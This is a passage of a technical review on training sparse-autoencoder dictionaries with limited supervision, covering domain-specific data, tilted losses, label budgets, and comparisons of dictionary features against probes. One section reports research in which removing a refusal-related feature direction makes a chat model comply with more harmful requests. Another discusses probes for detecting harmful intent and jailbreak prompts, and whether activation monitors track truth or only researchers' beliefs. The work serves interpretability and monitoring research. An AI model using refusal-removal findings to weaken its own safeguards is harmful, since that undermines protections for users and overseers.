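Dense retrieval beat keyword retrieval on both test sets, and both methods beat fine-tuning on all of OpenWebText when the test text was physics papers. Keyword retrieval did much worse on the questions and instructions, probably because it favours passages worded like the seed set, so its results carry over the style of the papers. With gradient reranking, keyword retrieval matched reranked dense retrieval on the papers. Reranking improved dense retrieval only slightly, so a researcher using dense retrieval could leave it out.

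Muhamed and colleagues also trained the dictionary for several passes on the seed set itself. It got better on physics papers but worse on questions and instructions, which suggests that it had overfitted to the template of the seed text. Testing only on more papers would have missed the decline.

An experiment on toxic language gave much the same ranking of methods. In that experiment, the researchers expanded 4,072 seed tokens to 5.25 million. Another experiment, on biographies, used a seed set of only five examples.

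Better prediction does not show that the dictionary has gained entries for rare concepts, so Muhamed and colleagues also examined individual features. For each feature, they listed the ten tokens whose scores its direction raises most. They counted how many of the tokens in physics papers appeared on at least one list. The dictionary trained on text selected by dense retrieval covered more of the rare tokens than the one fine-tuned on general text, and many of these were physics terms. The count misses concepts that have no word of their own, such as an argument by symmetry.

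In a second, less favourable check, Muhamed and colleagues had a language model describe the features, much as Cunningham and colleagues did, and tested how well the descriptions predicted the features' activity on new passages. The specialised dictionary's descriptions did no better than the general baseline's unless the specialised one was trained with the tilted loss.

### Tilting the loss towards rare cases

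Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so it can neglect a rare concept at little cost. The tilted loss replaces the average over the $N$ examples in a batch with

$$\tilde L(t)=\frac1t\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{\,tL_i}\Big),$$

where $L_i$ is the ordinary loss on example $i$ and $t$ is the tilt. As $t$ approaches zero, this becomes the average. As $t$ grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch.

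Take a batch with losses of 1, 1, 1 and 9, in which the fourth example contains a rare concept with no entry. The average is 3.0. With a tilt of 1, the loss is

$$\log\frac{3e^{1}+e^{9}}{4}=\log\frac{8.2+8103.1}{4}\approx 7.6 .$$

Tilting affects training more than it affects the loss, which rises from 3.0 to 7.6. The gradient of the tilted loss weights each example by $e^{tL_i}$, divided by the sum of these terms over the batch. The rare example gets 99.9 per cent of the weight, compared with 25 per cent under the average loss. Muhamed and colleagues used tilts of 500 and one billion, which in effect train on only the example with the highest loss in each batch.

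Such a strong emphasis is risky because the worst example might be garbled text or a massive activation rather than a rare concept. Muhamed and colleagues also warn of numerical instability and slower convergence at high tilts.

With the tilted loss, features become active on more inputs, so together they miss fewer rare concepts. The main drawback is that each feature matches any single concept less precisely. Muhamed and colleagues recommend the tilted loss for detecting rare and possibly harmful behaviour, where a false alarm matters less than a miss. They prefer the ordinary loss for fine control over a concept.

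In a tiny model trained on children's stories, with dictionaries of 64 features, the tilted dictionary had a slightly higher average error than the ordinary one but a lower maximum error. Its errors on rare tokens were also smaller and more even. Its directions were more spread out, with 40 principal components needed to describe their variation instead of 21. Some of its features specialised in rare concepts, while others covered a wider mix of frequent and rare concepts than the ordinary dictionary's features did.

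In the physics experiment, the tilted dictionaries covered more rare tokens than the ordinary specialised one. They preserved the model's predictions about as well when between 85 and 100 features were active per token, but did worse outside that range. The breadth of their features may explain why the descriptions were better. A feature for "anything about particle detectors" is easier to describe and predict than one for a single type of detector, but it would be less useful to a researcher looking for that type.

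### Dictionaries for medical text

O'Neill and colleagues narrowed the approach further by training whole dictionaries on medical text. They combined six sets of medical questions into about 195,000 examples, or roughly 50 million tokens. They trained dictionaries with 16,384 to about a million features on activations from layer 20 of the language models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They compared these with GemmaScope, a public collection of dictionaries for the same models, trained on general text.

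The medical dictionaries explained about 15 to 20 per cent more of the variance than the general ones at every level of sparsity, and the model's predictions degraded less when it ran on their reconstructions. O'Neill and colleagues also used the error analysis of Engels and colleagues and found that a linear map could predict less of the medical dictionaries' remaining error. This fits the idea that the general dictionaries had left out directions that the medical ones included.

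The printed features are more informative for someone looking for a specific concept. The medical dictionary had features for infectious mononucleosis, fractures of the femur and the hair cells of the ear. GemmaScope's examples included features for the word "often", forms of "get" and the articles "a" and "an". These are selected examples, so they don't show how common each type is. Both lists have description scores above 0.9, and the feature for "get" scores 0.99. A high score shows that a description fits a feature, but the feature may still not be useful for the domain.

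Some of the medical features also look like proxies. O'Neill and colleagues labelled one "lapse feature". It was active on "prolapse of the mitral valve" and "uterine prolapse", which affect different organs, so it may represent a string of letters instead of a medical condition. Another was active on words for exceptions, such as "except". About 94 per cent of the examples came from a single collection of medical entrance-exam questions, and exams often ask which answer is the exception. The feature may reflect the exam format as much as medicine.

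Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, combined medical text with labels. They worked on search, where a network turns a question and each passage into vectors and returns the passages closest to the question. Their dictionary represents each vector by a few active features. Besides the reconstruction error, training minimises

$$-\log\frac{e^{s^{+}/\tau}}{e^{s^{+}/\tau}+\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}},$$

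where $s^+$ is the cosine between the features of a question and those of a passage labelled relevant, the $s_j$ are its cosines with other passages, and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss is small when the relevant passage is much closer than the others.

With 256 active features per text, the search score for one general-purpose network rose from 53.1 to 60.5 on new questions from the training collection. The score fell by 2.6 to 3.4 points on three other medical collections and rose by about one point on another two. Most of the gain came from the labels. A version without sparsity, trained on reconstruction alone, did no better than the original vectors, even on the training collection.

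The features' meanings partly transferred to other text collections. Bouchacourt and Brison wrote descriptions from the training collection and had a language model use them to predict which features would be active in other texts. The predictions' correlation with actual activity was 0.44 on the training collection and between 0.23 and 0.33 on the others. The averaged judgements of five medical experts were correct for 27 of 30 passages, but that test drew its features from the 60 with the best automatic scores.

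### Adding a second dictionary

Fine-tuning can damage what a general dictionary already represents. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, therefore leave the general dictionary unchanged and train a small second one on its errors. If $\hat x$ is the general dictionary's reconstruction of an activation $x$, the second dictionary receives $x$ and learns to output

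$$e=x-\hat x .$$

The new reconstruction is the sum of the two dictionaries' outputs. The second dictionary's output has no constant offset, so it is zero when none of its features is active.

Koriagin and colleagues tested this on Qwen-2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, using chemistry text, Russian web pages and United Nations debates. The second dictionary for each domain had 1,024 features, about five of them active per token, and was trained on a billion tokens. The share of variance explained rose from 0.571 to 0.716 on chemistry text and from 0.455 to 0.725 on Russian text. It fell by at most 0.002 on general text.

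The debates allow a comparison with other ways of adapting the same dictionary. All figures are shares of variance explained.

| Method | General text | UN debates |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.719 | 0.693 |
| Second dictionary trained on the error | 0.719 | 0.774 |
| 1,024 new entries in the old dictionary | 0.716 | 0.774 |
| Transplanting the 1,024 entries that fine-tuning changed most | 0.719 | 0.703 |
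| Fine-tuning the whole dictionary | 0.515 | 0.850 |

The fine-tuned dictionary did best on the debates by a wide margin, but its score on general text fell sharply. It also activated 81 features per token there, up from 50 before fine-tuning. A researcher who will only analyse debates may accept this, but a monitor that reads all of a model's text could give false alarms. The second dictionary avoids the problem, although adding new entries to the old dictionary worked almost as well.

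Training on errors can split a target concept between two dictionaries, which is a drawback for a researcher who wants it in a single feature. Suppose the target's direction is $t=0.8a+0.6b$, where $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and the general dictionary already has an entry for $a$. It reconstructs $0.8a$ and leaves an error of $0.6b$. The second dictionary then learns the direction $b$, whose cosine with the target is only 0.6. Koriagin and colleagues found that their new features resemble the old ones less than rival methods' features do, and they take this as a sign of novelty. But the same result would appear if some of the new features were leftover parts of concepts that the old dictionary had partly captured.

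### Refusal in chat data

Testing whether training on domain text helps a dictionary capture a particular concept is easier when the concept's direction is already known. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) used refusal, a chat model's tendency to decline harmful requests. Earlier work had estimated the refusal direction as the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions.

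Two dictionaries, each with 32,768 features, were trained on layer 13 of Qwen-1.5-0.5B-Chat, using 400 million tokens each. One was trained on the Pile, a large general collection of text, and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Both datasets were put in the model's chat format, so formatting doesn't explain the difference between the dictionaries.

They then tried to rebuild the refusal direction from a limited number of features. The general dictionary needed more than 32 features to beat a single feature from the chat dictionary. That chat feature was active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The closest feature in the general dictionary responded to words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", so it seems to represent references to harm. One would expect this if harmful text is common on the web but harmful instructions are rare.

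Removing the chat feature's direction from the activations made the model comply with more harmful requests than removing the general feature's direction did. It also led to slightly more compliance than removing the refusal direction itself. The difference between the two features was larger than you would expect from the dictionaries' ordinary quality scores. On chat text, the chat dictionary explained 81 per cent of the variance and the general one 75 per cent.

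Kissane and colleagues also trained dictionaries on the base model, the version before chat training. A dictionary trained on the base model with chat text matched the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with general text, so the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. These results come from one small model with one dictionary per data set, so it is unclear how much they depend on the dictionaries' random initialization.

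### Chat dictionaries and probes for harmful intent

Kissane and colleagues compared dictionaries with one another, but a researcher with labels could train a probe instead. In a 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared dictionaries with probes for detecting harmful intent in a user's prompt, whether or not the model refuses.

They trained probes for the chat version of Gemma-2-9B on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from different sources. Some harmful prompts came with a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around a model's refusals. The test set used jailbreaks absent from training and also included prompts that only look harmful, such as a request to repeat a harmful question in capital letters.

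A linear probe on the activations had an AUROC of 0.999 on this test set. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The best single feature of a general dictionary did much worse, and fine-tuning the dictionary on chat data closed only about half of the gap. About 20 features together were enough to fit the training data and ordinary held-out prompts, but they still did worse than the probe on the new sources and jailbreaks. Smith and colleagues had expected them to do better than the probe there, because a few interpretable features should be less able to fit accidental patterns.

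Training new dictionaries from scratch on chat data worked about as well as fine-tuning existing ones. Adding the probes' training prompts to the fine-tuning text made no significant difference. The added prompts had no labels, so repeating them could make harmful intent more frequent in the text but could not single it out. Noise in the experiment may also have hidden a small effect.

Smith and colleagues offer several explanations. Harmful intent may be a mixture of many concepts that no single feature should represent. The dictionary may also have missed some of the directions involved, since even a probe trained on its reconstructions did worse on the new prompts than one trained on the original activations, by 0.048 for the general dictionary and 0.039 for the fine-tuned one. Finally, the dictionary may represent accidental patterns as clearly as the target, in which case choosing a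 few features does not protect against them.

The dictionary helped to find a spurious pattern in the data. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was among those that best separated harmful from harmless prompts. Smith and colleagues corrected this imbalance before training the final probes, so the probes' excellent results are partly due to the dictionary.

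*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that dictionary features had no consistent advantage over simple baselines. The baselines could also detect accidental patterns in data sets. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* studied whether a model recognises that a question is answerable. Probes on the activations outperformed dictionary features within each domain, and the features transferred inconsistently to new domains. These results support the advice of Lamsiyah and colleagues to compare dictionary features with a probe when the target is known in advance.

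### Choosing the seed set is supervision

Muhamed and colleagues call their method unsupervised because it uses no labels for individual examples. But the researcher chooses the seed set, which determines what the dictionary can learn.

Training a dictionary on text from one domain favours that domain's concepts, but the most common of them still get entries first. Suppose medical text makes up 1 per cent of a general collection, in which drug interactions occur once in a million tokens and names of diseases once in 10,000. If both occur only in medical text, training on that text alone makes each a hundred times more frequent, so drug interactions occur once in 10,000 tokens and names of diseases once in 100. Drug interactions become more common relative to concepts from outside medicine, but names of diseases are still a hundred times as common as drug interactions.

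A seed set made up only of passages about drug interactions would make the target even more frequent, but a collection can also be too narrow. In a discussion of the refusal results, one reply to *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* suggests that a dictionary with more entries than it needs may split concepts into niche combinations. A target that never varies in the training text gets no entry, because most dictionaries add a constant offset to every reconstruction, and this offset can reproduce anything present at every training token without any active feature. The text therefore has to include passages without the target, preferably ones similar in style and subject to the passages that contain it.

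Biases in the seed set carry over to the dictionary, as Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge, and retrieval can amplify them. If all the seed passages about drug interactions are printed warnings, dense retrieval will favor similar text. It may return millions of tokens about side effects and dosage but little text in which a doctor discusses two drugs with a patient. The dictionary could then learn a feature for warnings instead of drug interactions, and a test drawn from the same text would not distinguish the two.

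A researcher can reduce this risk by drawing the seed passages from several sources and formats and reading a sample of the retrieved text before training. They can also keep one format out of the seed set and test the dictionary on it, as Muhamed and colleagues did with the physics questions and instructions.

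## How much supervision is needed

Published label counts are hard to compare because a label may be a yes-or-no tag on a text or the values of six factors in an image, and because many researchers also use labels after training, to tune a method or choose among its results. The table below lists the labels used during and after training.

Three of the studies are about image models. *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues, 2019) trained and chose disentangled models with a few labelled images. *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models* (Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou, 2023) trained classifiers that first predict concepts such as beak colour and then infer the species of bird. *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, 2026) removed misleading features from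 image classifiers. For language models, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to detect concepts and steer towards them. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) responded to *AxBench* with steering features chosen using tags from web forums.

| Study | Problem | Labels for the main step | Further labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser and Wielopolski | anchoring red in a small autoencoder | about 83 "red" labels on 512 colours | every test colour's similarity to red, to choose among 60 runs |
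| Yang and colleagues | binding six attributes of invented people to dictionary entries | attribute and answer for up to 12,000 questions | results of attribute swaps, to choose the steering strength |
| Joshi and colleagues | separating concepts such as language and gender | none, but 100 to 200 word pairs | concept labels, to match coordinates to concepts |
| Goyal and colleagues | finding gender and income level in biographies | behaviour class of 20,000 biographies | concept labels, to tune the network's size |
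| Muhamed and colleagues | a dictionary for physics | none, but 9,200 tokens of seed text | the choice of the seed text |
| Locatello and colleagues | separating the factors of simple images | all factors of 100 or 1,000 images | a tenth of these labels, to choose among 36 runs |
| Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou | recognising 200 bird species | 31 to 312 concepts for each training image | the species in each training image |
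| Ahsan and colleagues | removing shortcuts from image classifiers | presence of the shortcut in 50 images | 800 labelled validation images |
| Wu and colleagues | detecting and steering 500 concepts per layer | 144 texts per concept | 70 graded responses per concept, to choose the steering strength |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | steering with dictionary features | forum tags, each on at least 50 posts | 400 graded responses per feature, to choose the strength; grades on seven forums, to tune the method |

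### Labels outside the training set

The last column should be counted because the published results depend on it. For example, someone with only the 83 "red" labels could not have picked the best of Fraser and Wielopolski's 60 runs.

Using labels to choose a feature also fits the choice to those particular labels. Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 features, and each predicts a yes-or-no label at random. Each feature has a 0.13 per cent chance of getting at least 17 of 20 labels right, so about one in the dictionary will do so by luck. That feature is at least 85 per cent accurate on the 20 labels but will be right about half the time on new texts. The researcher needs fresh labels to find this out, which adds to the supervision needed.

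Tuning can take more labels than training. To choose how strongly to steer towards a concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths, each on five instructions. A language model then graded each of the 70 responses for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. This gave 210 grades per concept, compared with 144 training labels. Such grades are cheap, but they are still labels and contain errors. Jørgensen and Hansen used the same kind of grading and found that some responses that matched the concept got the lowest grade for it.

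Researchers do not always count the supervision they use. They sometimes pick a model by looking at the images it produces, and Locatello and colleagues argue for making this kind of supervision explicit. The choice of prompt can matter as much. In one sentiment experiment cited by Lamsiyah and colleagues, an intervention improved the score by 37 points with one prompt template and 3 with another, so anyone who picked the template by its score would have gained a lot from the test labels. Lamsiyah and colleagues also describe a method that corrects a model's answer after distracting documents have misled it. The method adjusts dictionary features towards the correct answer, so the researcher has to know that answer beforehand.

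### Enough labels to find a direction

Labels have to separate the target concept from both random variation and its proxies. The number of labels needed for the first is largely unrelated to the number needed for the second.

For random variation, suppose an activation has $d$ entries, each with independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and the target shifts the activation by a distance $\Delta$ in some direction. The researcher labels $n$ examples with the target and $n$ without it, and takes the difference between the two means. Each mean has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$ per entry, so the noise in the difference has an expected squared length of $2d\sigma^2/n$. If $d$ is large, the cosine between the estimated and the true direction is about

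$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{2d\sigma^2}{n\Delta^2}}} .$$

With 2,000 entries and a shift of $5\sigma$, ten examples of each kind give a direction whose cosine with the target is 0.24. A classifier using this direction, with a threshold halfway between the two classes, would be right on 73 per cent of new examples. With 160 examples of each kind, the cosine is 0.71 and the accuracy 96 per cent. With 640, they are 0.89 and 99 per cent. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so the numbers will differ in practice. But the example shows that a direction can classify well while pointing well away from the target, so a monitor needs fewer labels than an edit that must not change other concepts.

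Picking an existing dictionary feature can take fewer labels still, provided the dictionary has one for the target. Twelve labels are usually enough to rule out a match by chance among ten coordinates, as calculated earlier, but a dictionary of 16,384 features has many more candidates. With six examples of each kind, each unrelated feature has a probability of $2/924$ of separating them perfectly, so about 35 features would do so by chance. With twelve of each kind, the probability falls to $2/\binom{24}{12}$, or one in 1.35 million, and the expected number of such features to 0.012. This assumes that the right feature makes no mistakes and that the others vary in strength from text to text. Real features are zero on most texts and do make mistakes, so the researcher should plan for more than 24 labels.

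None of these formulas accounts for proxies. If a proxy is correlated with the target concept in the labelled texts, adding more texts of the same kind only gives a more precise estimate of the mixture of the two.

### Enough disagreements to exclude a proxy

Only examples on which the target and the proxy disagree can tell them apart. Suppose they disagree on a fraction $e$ of the texts from which the researcher draws at random. The probability that $n$ texts contain no disagreement is $(1-e)^n$. To see at least one with a probability of 95 per cent, the researcher needs $(1-e)^n\le 0.05$, and therefore

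$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-e)} .$$

| Disagreement between target and proxy | Random labels needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0% | no number is enough |

For small $e$, the formula gives a value close to $3/e$. In the last row, $\ln(1-e)$ is zero, so the formula has no finite value. The banana experiment of Farquhar and colleagues is the opposite case. They added the word "banana" to reviews at random, so it disagreed with the review's sentiment about half the time, and a probe trained with labels easily learned to ignore it.

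One disagreement between the proxy and the intended concept is a bare minimum. If 149 labels include only one, a classifier that follows the proxy is still right on the other 148. If 1 per cent of the labels are wrong, the same set contains about 1.5 errors on average, and these look just like disagreements. Ten disagreements would be safer, but if they occur in 2 per cent of examples, it takes about 780 random labels to have a 95 per cent chance of getting that many.

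Instead of labeling random texts, a researcher who suspects a particular proxy can write or look up ten texts where the concept and the proxy disagree. For "surgeon" and gender, these would be five texts about female surgeons and five about men in other professions. These ten texts distinguish the concept from the proxy as well as 780 random ones would. This works only for proxies the researcher has thought of, so random labels are still useful for catching others. Labels on texts from a second source help more, because two factors that always coincide in one collection may not coincide in another.

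Even many disagreements may not be enough if the proxy remains useful for predicting the target. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou gave each bird species its own background colour and used it in 80 per cent of that species' training images. In the rest, the colour was misleading or absent. An ordinary classifier still relied on the colour, and its accuracy fell from 86.9 to 27.7 per cent on test images in which only 30 per cent of backgrounds matched the species. The accuracy of the best concept-based classifier, which was also trained on concept labels, fell from 85.8 to 36.2 per cent. A classifier that uses both the bird and the background does better on such training data than one that ignores the background. To remove this advantage, the researcher has to balance the data until the proxy predicts the target no better than chance, or give the disagreements more weight in training.

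### What small label sets have achieved

The 2019 study by Locatello and colleagues is the main source for the claim that labelling 0.01 to 0.5 per cent of the data is enough for disentanglement. Its networks are small and dated, but it distinguishes two ways of using labels. In the first, the researchers trained 36 models without labels and used 100 labelled images to pick the best. In the second, they added a loss term that ties each coordinate to a labelled factor, trained on 90 of the labelled images and used the other ten to choose among runs.

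The second method did better in 70.5 per cent of comparisons across data sets and measures. That share fell to 67.5 per cent when each label had a 10 per cent chance of being random, and to 64.8 per cent when the labels distinguished at most five values per factor. When the labels covered only two factors of each image, the two methods did equally well. The researchers therefore advise labelling more factors coarsely rather than fewer factors precisely. Networks trained on the labelled images alone did worse than those that also learned from unlabelled images.

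"100 labels" means 100 images with a value for every factor, or 600 values on Shapes3D. The data sets contain every combination of factors, so a typical set of 100 images includes many on which two given factors disagree. The study shows that a small number of labels can overcome noise, but it gives no evidence about a target that is tied to a proxy.

A small percentage of labels can still be a large number. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou tested labelling 10, 25, 50 or 100 per cent of the concepts. Lowering the percentage reduced the number of concepts but not the number of labelled images. Their bird collection has 11,788 images and 312 concepts, so even 10 per cent of the concepts requires up to 365,000 labels.

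| Model | Species accuracy with 10% of concepts | With 100% of concepts |
|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 82.3% | 82.3% |
| Concept and species predictors trained separately | 33.6% | 76.0% |
| Both trained together | 75.2% | 80.1% |
| The paper's method | 82.4% | 84.1% |

The models in the second and third rows both infer the species from about 31 concept predictions, yet the jointly trained one is more than twice as accurate. Its predictions probably carry information about the species beyond the concepts they are named after. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou tested their own method for this leakage by forcing each prediction to be yes or no during training. With the full list of concepts, accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. They did not report this test for the short lists, where extra information would improve accuracy more.

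Ahsan and colleagues used 50 labels in a more realistic setting, where the target and proxy are closely linked. In one of their two data sets, the classifier has to recognise malignant skin tumours. Half of the benign tumours appear with a coloured bandage, compared with 0.5 per cent of the malignant ones, so the classifier learns to treat bandages as a sign of a benign tumour. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the classifier's activations, measured how strongly each feature correlates with the presence of a bandage, and set the top 1 per cent of features to zero.

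The correlation is computed from 25 images of benign tumours with a bandage and 25 without. Since all 50 tumours are benign, a feature for malignancy should not correlate with the bandage. Using only benign tumours also saves a lot of work, because other methods need examples of malignant tumours with bandages, and finding 25 of those takes about 5,000 images of malignant tumours.

The second data set, Waterbirds, contains images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In 95 per cent of the training images, the background matches the bird's usual habitat. The table gives the lowest accuracy among the combinations of class and shortcut. "Retraining" is the better of two established methods, both of which used labelled images of all four combinations.

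| Data and network | No correction | Dictionary, 50 labels | Retraining, 100 labels | Retraining, 800 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin tumours, AlexNet | 38.6% | 51.6% | 47.0% | 66.5% |
| Skin tumours, ResNet50 | 33.5% | 74.3% | 27.7% | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 45.6% | 58.4% | 72.1% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet50 | 67.9% | 81.8% | 78.4% | 83.4% |

With few labels, the dictionary method did better than retraining in three of four cases. With 800 labels, retraining was clearly better on AlexNet and about as good on ResNet50. More labels hardly helped the dictionary method on ResNet50, where 25 images per group were enough to find the features.

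The researchers also had 800 labelled validation images. Anyone who used such a set to decide how many features to mute would need 850 labels in total. Ahsan and colleagues argue that this step is unnecessary, because accuracy rose quickly and then stayed level until they had muted over 70 per cent of the features. They did not compare their method with the simpler one of using the same 50 images to compute the mean difference between activations with and without a bandage, then deleting that single direction. That comparison would have shown whether the dictionary was needed.

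### The same labels in a linear probe

Wu and colleagues made this kind of comparison for language models, using descriptions of dictionary features for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B as their concepts. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that include it, and 72 of Gemma's ordinary responses served as negative examples. The test texts also contained harder negatives, which use a related word in a different sense, such as "bridge" the card game for a concept about bridges.

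| Method | Uses the 144 labels | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | yes | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | yes | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| One direction trained for both tasks | yes | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Dictionary feature with the best score on the labels | yes | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | yes | 0.914 | – |
| Dictionary feature with the matching description | no | 0.695 | 0.165 |
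| Prompting a language model | no | 0.929 | 0.894 |

Using the 144 labels to pick a dictionary feature closed nine tenths of the gap between the described feature and the mean difference. A paper that reported 0.917 for an "unsupervised" dictionary without mentioning those labels would badly mislead readers.

Word counts did almost as well as the chosen feature, so the detection test gives little evidence about concepts that have no typical vocabulary. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the positive training examples and Gemma wrote all the negative ones, so a method could also separate them by author instead of by concept. Such a method would do worse on the harder negatives, because GPT-4o-mini wrote those too.

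The probe was among the best detectors but nearly the worst steering method. One likely reason is that a probe's weights also cancel noise, so its direction can differ from the direction activations move when the concept appears. Labels that train a good detector may therefore still yield a poor steering vector. Prompting was the best steering method and needed no labels.

Jørgensen and Hansen partly reversed the steering result in May 2026. They suspected that the automatic descriptions of the features had caused it. Their method uses each dictionary feature as a classifier, counting a post as positive if the feature is active on a large enough share of its tokens. It compares these classifications with the tags that users gave their posts on forums about subjects such as cooking, law and sports, and keeps the 50 best-matching features for each forum. On several forums, these features steered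 Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, had done in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, but prompting still worked better.

The method also worked on four forums and a layer that Jørgensen and Hansen had kept out of their tuning, so the improvement isn't just a product of that tuning. But the method starts from the features and looks for tags that fit them, and a researcher with a fixed target cannot swap that target for one of the 50 concepts that the dictionary represents best. The forum tags are also simpler than the original descriptions, which improved prompting as well. Jørgensen and Hansen believe that Wu and colleagues used one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues report choosing it for each concept, so individual tuning alone cannot explain the difference. The new study shows that supervised selection can find dictionary features that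 steer well. It did not compute mean differences from the same tagged posts, so we don't know whether those features beat a direction computed directly from the labels.

For detection, the most thorough comparison is *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which covers 113 yes-or-no tasks on Gemma-2-9B, from recognising front-page headlines to judging logical entailment. The dictionary probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between the two classes. The researchers imitated someone who tries several methods and applies the one with the best validation score to new data, and they tested whether adding dictionary probes to the options improved the results.

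On average, the dictionary probes did not improve results at any of the 20 training sizes, which ranged from 2 to 1,024 labels. They did not help with unbalanced classes either. When up to half of the labels were flipped, validation scores were unreliable, so the researchers compared one dictionary probe directly with an ordinary one and again found no advantage. With plenty of clean labels, a dictionary probe scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly.

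They favoured the ordinary probes by working at the layer where those probes did best, but they also selected the dictionary settings by average test score, which should have helped the dictionaries.

The dictionary probes often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. In one task, probes trained on English texts had to recognise the phrase "living room" in another language. Of the eight features that differed most between the classes, one was for mentions of living rooms and another for materials in scientific experiments. The researchers had a language model rank the eight by relevance, and keeping only the top one raised the AUROC by 0.024. They had told the language model how the test texts would differ, so this gain, too, came from extra supervision.

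### When a probe is enough

To detect a known target, a probe or a mean difference is the natural first choice, as Smith and colleagues' results on harmful prompts also suggest. For steering, the first method to try is a prompt, followed by a mean difference. Lamsiyah and colleagues ask that comparisons with a dictionary give each method the same amount of tuning as well as the same labels. If one method is tried at 20 steering strengths and the other at only one, the comparison is unfair even with equal training labels.

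Discovery is useful when researchers don't yet know what to label. If they don't know what distinguishes two groups of texts, for example, a dictionary can suggest candidates. It can also suggest proxies to include among the chosen disagreements, as the question-mark feature did for harmful prompts, though simple baselines can often find the same flaws. A dictionary may be worth training when many people study the same model, because they can share it and each person needs labels only to pick and check features. The bandage experiment suggests that a dictionary may also help when there are too few labels for retraining.

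### A worked budget

Suppose a researcher wants a monitor that detects requests for medical advice, but suspects it may rely on two proxies, medical vocabulary and question marks. If about half of the available texts are such requests, 300 random labels give roughly 150 examples of each class. They also give a 95 per cent chance of revealing a proxy that disagrees with the target on at least 1 per cent of texts. For each suspected proxy, the researcher labels another 20 texts chosen because the proxy and the target disagree, which adds 40 labels. A fifth of the random labels and a fifth of the chosen ones can be set aside for selecting the layer and other settings. Another 100 random labels, used for neither training nor selecting settings, bring the total to 440 and are enough to measure an accuracy of 90 per cent to within about 6 percentage points.

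A rare target requires reading more texts. If only one text in 100 asks for medical advice, 300 random texts contain about three positive examples, and finding 150 would mean reading about 15,000 texts. Searching for words such as "symptom" is much faster, but every positive example found this way contains a search word, which makes the search words a proxy for the target. The chosen disagreements should then include requests for medical advice that use none of the search words, and texts that use them without asking for advice.

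## Testing whether the concept found is the target or a proxy

A general objection to weak supervision is that someone had to judge that each label, pair and seed text fits the target concept. Training on this material may therefore find the property "a researcher would label this so", which agrees with the target wherever the researcher judges correctly. The two hardly ever differ for "surgeon", but for the truth of a statement they differ on questions that people get wrong or cannot answer, which is where a monitor would be most useful.

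### Truth and what people believe

Farquhar and colleagues' proofs and experiments cover searches without labels, but they also see two problems with using labels. There is no well-defined procedure for establishing what a model knows, as opposed to what people think it knows. And if a model knows things that people don't, nobody can supply the correct labels for those things.

They also expect the model to represent many sets of beliefs besides its own knowledge. Text on the internet comes from people with different politics, superstitions and cultures, so features for what each group believes would help a model predict that text. These beliefs have a logical structure similar to that of knowledge, because someone who thinks a statement is true usually thinks its negation is false. Some of these sets of beliefs would also match a careful researcher's on almost everything. A probe trained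 on that researcher's labels could learn "what a well-informed person would say" and make no errors on any question the researcher can check.

Mistakes in the labels make it more likely that the concept found is a proxy. Suppose a dictionary has one feature that tracks the truth perfectly and another that tracks the researcher's beliefs perfectly, and the researcher is wrong about 5 per cent of statements. The truth feature matches all of 20 random labels with a probability of $0.95^{20}$, or 36 per cent. With 100 labels, the probability falls to 0.6 per cent. The belief feature matches every label, so it scores higher whenever the truth feature misses one, and adding more of the researcher's labels makes it more likely to be chosen.

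### How far a few labels can go

One reply is to label only a few cases that are beyond doubt and use the structure of the unlabelled activations to determine the rest. In the example, the truth feature and the belief feature would then both match every label, so the labels would no longer favour the wrong one, though they would still rule out thousands of unrelated features.

But a tie doesn't select the truth feature either. The result depends on which of the two features the dictionary contains or, if the researcher trains a probe, on which is more prominent. The result can change from run to run.

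Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, suggest using human labels as a partial reference for image models. They learn one direction for each labelled concept and check whether a few dictionary features, added together with non-negative weights, can reproduce it. They take success as a sign that the dictionary is plausible, but not as proof, because the labelled concepts reflect the choices and biases of the people who labelled them. The check also does not cover concepts that people cannot label.

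The other approach is to name a rival concept and collect examples on which it disagrees with the target. This works well when the researcher controls the rival. For example, Farquhar and colleagues inserted words and the opinions of a character named Alice into their examples at random, and their probes trained with labels still worked well.

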